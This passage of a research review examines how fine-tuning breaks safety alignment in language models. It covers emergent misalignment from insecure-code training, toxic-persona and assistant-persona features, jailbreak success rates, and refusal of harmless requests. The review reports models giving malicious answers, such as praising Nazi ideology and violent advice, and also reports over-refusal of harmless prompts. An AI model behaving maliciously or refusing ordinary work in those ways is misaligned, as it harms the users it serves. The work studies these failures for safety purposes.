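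DeepSeek made these students by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models, so the students could have kept old tendencies to comply while learning new ones to refuse, as in the example where a large contribution remains and another grows to oppose it. Two of these students have heads that suppress refusal, which fits this possibility, but nobody has compared those heads' contributions before and after distillation.

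## Fine-tuning that turns a helpful assistant harmful

Further fine-tuning is the change after alignment training most likely to upset a balance inside a model. The most striking case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Researchers at OpenAI found that such training strengthens some features and weakens others, which looks like a change in the balance between them. But weakening the second group in an aligned model often has little effect, so its good behavior does not seem to depend on such a balance.

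### Malice learned from insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe their discovery that a model trained to write insecure code can become harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without explanation, with code that contained a security flaw. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Other teams later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

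Training on secure code did not make the model malicious. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that whether the model becomes malicious depends on the apparent intent behind the answers it is trained on, as well as their content.

Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. A flip rate that counts only how often refusals turn into compliance would therefore miss most of the misalignment.

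The effect also does not require alignment training. When Betley and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the aligned version did after the same training. Base models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers, so a loss of alignment does not by itself explain the malicious answers. But the comparison between the base and aligned versions is rough, because the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, where it is hard to tell a malicious answer from insecure code.

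### Comparing the model before and after

To find out what changes inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. (This OpenAI team is not the one whose work on unlearning appears in the previous section.) They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model's activations at a middle layer. Their method has four steps:

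1. Run both versions of the model on the same 44 prompts and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each feature. Adding it to the original model tests whether it causes misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model tests whether misalignment depends on it.
4. Interpret the most influential features by reading the texts that activate them.

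The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature made it answer like a cartoon villain, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

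The feature may also explain why fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area affects its answers in others. Turning the feature up before fine-tuning lowered the training loss on every set of bad advice. Training can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a persona that the model already represents, and that persona affects answers on every topic.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, its misalignment score was only 7%, which came from a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. If safety training worked by holding back an active malicious persona, this version should already have been malicious. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the safety-trained version. In similar experiments using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training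 became more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training may offer some protection in that setting.

The toxic persona feature also seems able to become more active without producing much misaligned behavior. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the topic. Thirty-five steps of training on good health advice reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.5%, although the feature stayed above its original level. If the healthy model's behavior had rested on two nearly balanced opposing components, a clear rise in one should have changed at least some answers. However, a test with only 44 prompts could miss rare failures.

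### Assistant features that weaken

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (Dupré la Tour, December 2025) used the same method but started with the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most. Turning some of these back up made misaligned models behave well again. Many of the ten most effective features respond to explanations, advice or the start of an answer, which fits the role of a helpful assistant.

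The feature that fell the most was also the best at restoring good behavior. It brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. Each of the other restoring features made the answers less coherent. The feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

The two groups of features behaved differently in the healthy model.

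| Features | Steering in the original GPT-4o | Steering in misaligned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned personas | Turning them up causes misalignment | Turning them down reduces it |
| Helpful assistant | Turning them down often has little effect | Turning them up reduces it |

Suppose a healthy model's assistant features contribute 10 toward good behavior and its malicious personas contribute 9 against it. Weakening the assistant features by a fifth would then make the model malicious. If the personas instead contribute almost nothing until bad training strengthens them, weakening the assistant features would make the model less like an assistant but not malicious. If bad training then raises the personas' contribution to 9 and lowers the assistant features' contribution to 5, either restoring the assistant features or suppressing the personas is enough to repair the model.

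The second set of numbers fits all four cells of the table. With those numbers, strong opposition would exist only in the misaligned model, and the healthy model's cancellation ratio would be close to 1. Dupré la Tour similarly writes that the personas drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. He compared answers with the assistant persona feature turned down and turned up. Those with it turned down were "creative, abstract, and whimsical", so they departed from the assistant's style but were not malicious.

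The asymmetry is not conclusive, because the experiment turned down one feature at a time and other assistant features could have compensated, as dormant refusal features sometimes do. It also found limited effects for many, but not all, of the best protective features. Turning down a group of features together would be a stronger test.

These studies also do not measure signed contributions. A feature can become much more active without affecting the answer, as Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They therefore estimated each feature's effect on particular answers from a single model. If a is the activation vector, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's direction and g the gradient of the loss on an answer, then

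attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

A positive value means the feature made the answer more likely. The value is close to a signed contribution, and using it identified more features that could change the model's behavior than the before-and-after comparison did. But Dupré la Tour and Mossing kept only the 100 features that most favored misaligned answers over aligned ones, and a cancellation ratio would also need the features that favored aligned answers.

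### The same pattern in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the two copies. This comparison excludes changes that come merely from learning about the subject.

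Training on harmful advice produced misaligned answers in 16.7% to 35.0% of cases, while training on good advice never produced more than 0.42%. The kind of advice evidently mattered much more than further training itself. In all four models, harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those related to refusal, empathy and being an assistant. Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment.

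In models trained on bad medical advice, restoring a single weakened feature also sharply reduced misalignment, from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2 9B. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair. Vetter and colleagues do not report weakening the protective features in models without harmful fine-tuning, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes only from GPT-4o.

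The strengthened and weakened features may also reflect the same change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona to a single direction in a model's activations. Certain prompts and conversations can push a model away from the assistant end, and the paper calls the model's position "somewhat fragile". If assistant and non-assistant personas lie at opposite ends of one direction, moving toward one means moving away from the other. Fragility would then depend on how far a model can move along that direction before it stops behaving like the assistant.

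In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences between its activations gave a small set of directions, and the directions derived from four unrelated subjects overlapped strongly. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

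However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the removal may have worked by blocking that learning altogether. Because each direction runs from cautious to reckless, the experiment cannot show whether strengthening one persona matters more than weakening the other.

A single shared direction does not explain every case either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that the directions behind misalignment in different subjects were nearly at right angles, whereas earlier work had reported cosine similarities above 0.8.

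### Safety in the first few words

Before emergent misalignment was discovered, a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, cited in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024), had found that further training could weaken a model's safety, even with harmless data. In 2024, Qi and another group of colleagues proposed that safety training is shallow, affecting only the first few tokens of an answer.

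If safety training mainly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, an answer that begins by complying may continue that way, as some did in Kaya's tests of quantized models. Fine-tuning a model to start every answer by helping could have a similar effect, even if none of the examples are harmful. This explanation requires only that the effect of safety training is concentrated at the start of the answer, with a thin margin against compliance afterward.

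Li and Kim looked for such a choice of direction inside Llama models. They compared a model's internal state on a harmful request with its states when the same request was followed by the start of a refusal or of a compliant answer. The state on the request alone was closer to the refusal version in models with safety training, and closer to the compliant version in models trained only to follow instructions. They conclude that safety training teaches a simple choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, though they acknowledge that their evidence does not prove this.

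### Drift back toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposes a more general explanation, that alignment is easy to undo because it uses far less data than pretraining. The paper treats a model as a compression program. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so the better a model predicts text, the more it can compress it.

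Suppose that a model learns from several datasets together. The probability it should learn for a piece of text is then the average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes:

p = Σ |Dᵢ|pᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data, and D₃ a small new dataset. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and up to a constant factor,

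rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, alignment would deteriorate on the order of 10,000 times as fast. The two datasets have been compared to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring (alignment) much further than the stiff one (pretraining). The resulting tendency to return to pretraining has been called "elasticity".

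The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and the paper names this assumption as its main theoretical limitation. The proof also treats the three datasets as if the model learned them all at once. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining and the new data come last, so the order and the learning rate should matter as well as the amounts of data. The argument also doesn't involve the model's components, and a model could be pulled between two datasets without any of its heads or neurons opposing each other.

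The first experiment tested whether a model moves back toward pretraining more easily than away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three stages. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the two losses were sometimes as close as 0.1719 and 0.1721. But a lower loss does not necessarily mean an easier change, because the earlier copies' answers may have been more predictable.

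In the second experiment, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but declined faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe answers. In further tests, the initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama models with more pretraining.

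These results show that a little opposing data can undo a lot of alignment. They are weaker evidence that models return to their pretrained behavior, because training on unsafe answers would push any model toward unsafe answers. Neutral data would be a better test. In the toxicity experiments described earlier, training on harmless examples undid much less of the improvement in GPT-2 Medium than in Gemma-2B. The repair for quantized models that pushes them away from their base versions assumes that quantization causes a similar drift back toward the base model.

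Elasticity also does not explain emergent misalignment well. A return to pretraining should make a model resemble its base version, but Betley and colleagues found that base models became malicious only after fine-tuning on the insecure code.

### How the training method shapes refusal

How fragile a model's refusals are may depend on how it learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. ORPO, a relative of DPO, uses preferred and rejected answers.

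They then used activation patching to measure how much the most influential heads and MLPs increase or decrease refusal. A negative effect means the component suppresses refusal. The table combines these effects with the success rates of two sets of jailbreaks and the rate at which the models refused harmless requests.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused | Suppressing component reported |
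|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | One head, −0.33 |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | Same head, −0.20 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | Same head, −0.15 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | None |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | One MLP, −0.44 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | None |

The Llama results fit the idea that opposition makes refusal fragile, since jailbreaks succeeded less often when the suppressing head was weaker. The Gemma results do not, because jailbreaks succeeded more often after SFT than in the reasoning version, even though every component measured after SFT supported refusal (effects between +0.24 and +0.47) and the reasoning version had a strongly suppressing MLP. In Qwen, training with reasoning also produced a suppressing MLP, with an effect of −0.36, but the success rate on WildJailbreak was almost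 the same as after SFT (36.6% and 35.3%).

Nguyen and colleagues instead emphasize how concentrated refusal is within the model. In Llama, SFT made refusal depend mainly on attention heads, reasoning shifted the largest effect to one MLP, and ORPO spread it over several MLPs. They suggest that relying on attention heads leaves a model open to jailbreaks that use role-play or other rewording. But Gemma's refusal was evenly spread after SFT and still failed often, so concentration does not explain all the differences either.

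Some of ORPO's advantage over the other methods may come from its data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the others. An attempt to steer Llama's suppressing head produced repetitive text, so it did not show whether weakening that head would strengthen refusal. The main experiments did not include later fine-tuning, so they show how the training method shapes refusal but not which kind of refusal lasts longest.

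When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice with the same settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. On these prompts, the model must have been so close to the point of switching between refusal and compliance that tiny numerical differences could change its answer.

### Freezing the units that matter for safety

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by altering a few important parts of the model, keeping those parts fixed should preserve refusal. To test this, Li and Kim first identified the neurons and channels that matter for safety. They scored each unit by how much its activation varied across a set of prompts, multiplied by the squared size of the weights through which it acts. They calculated this score separately for safety prompts and ordinary tasks, then selected the units whose safety score was much larger.

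As in the pruning studies, safety in Llama-3-8B-Instruct depended heavily on a small part of the network. Deleting the 1.4% of units most specific to safety raised compliance with harmful requests from 15.5% to 86.5%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 61.2% to 57.6%. Deleting the 6.6% of units that seemed redundant slightly lowered compliance, to 12.5%.

Freezing certain safety-critical units during fine-tuning let models stay safe while learning new tasks. Li and Kim contrast this result with earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who identified important individual weights rather than whole neurons and channels.

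This result fits the view that safety is concentrated in certain units better than the view that it rests on opposing units. If refusal depended on supporting units slightly outweighing suppressing ones, freezing the supporting units would not be enough to preserve it, because fine-tuning could still strengthen the suppressing ones. But the score doesn't separate units that support refusal from units that suppress it, so the frozen group may have included both and preserved a balance between them. Sorting the units by the sign of their effect on refusal and freezing only the supporting ones would distinguish the two explanations.
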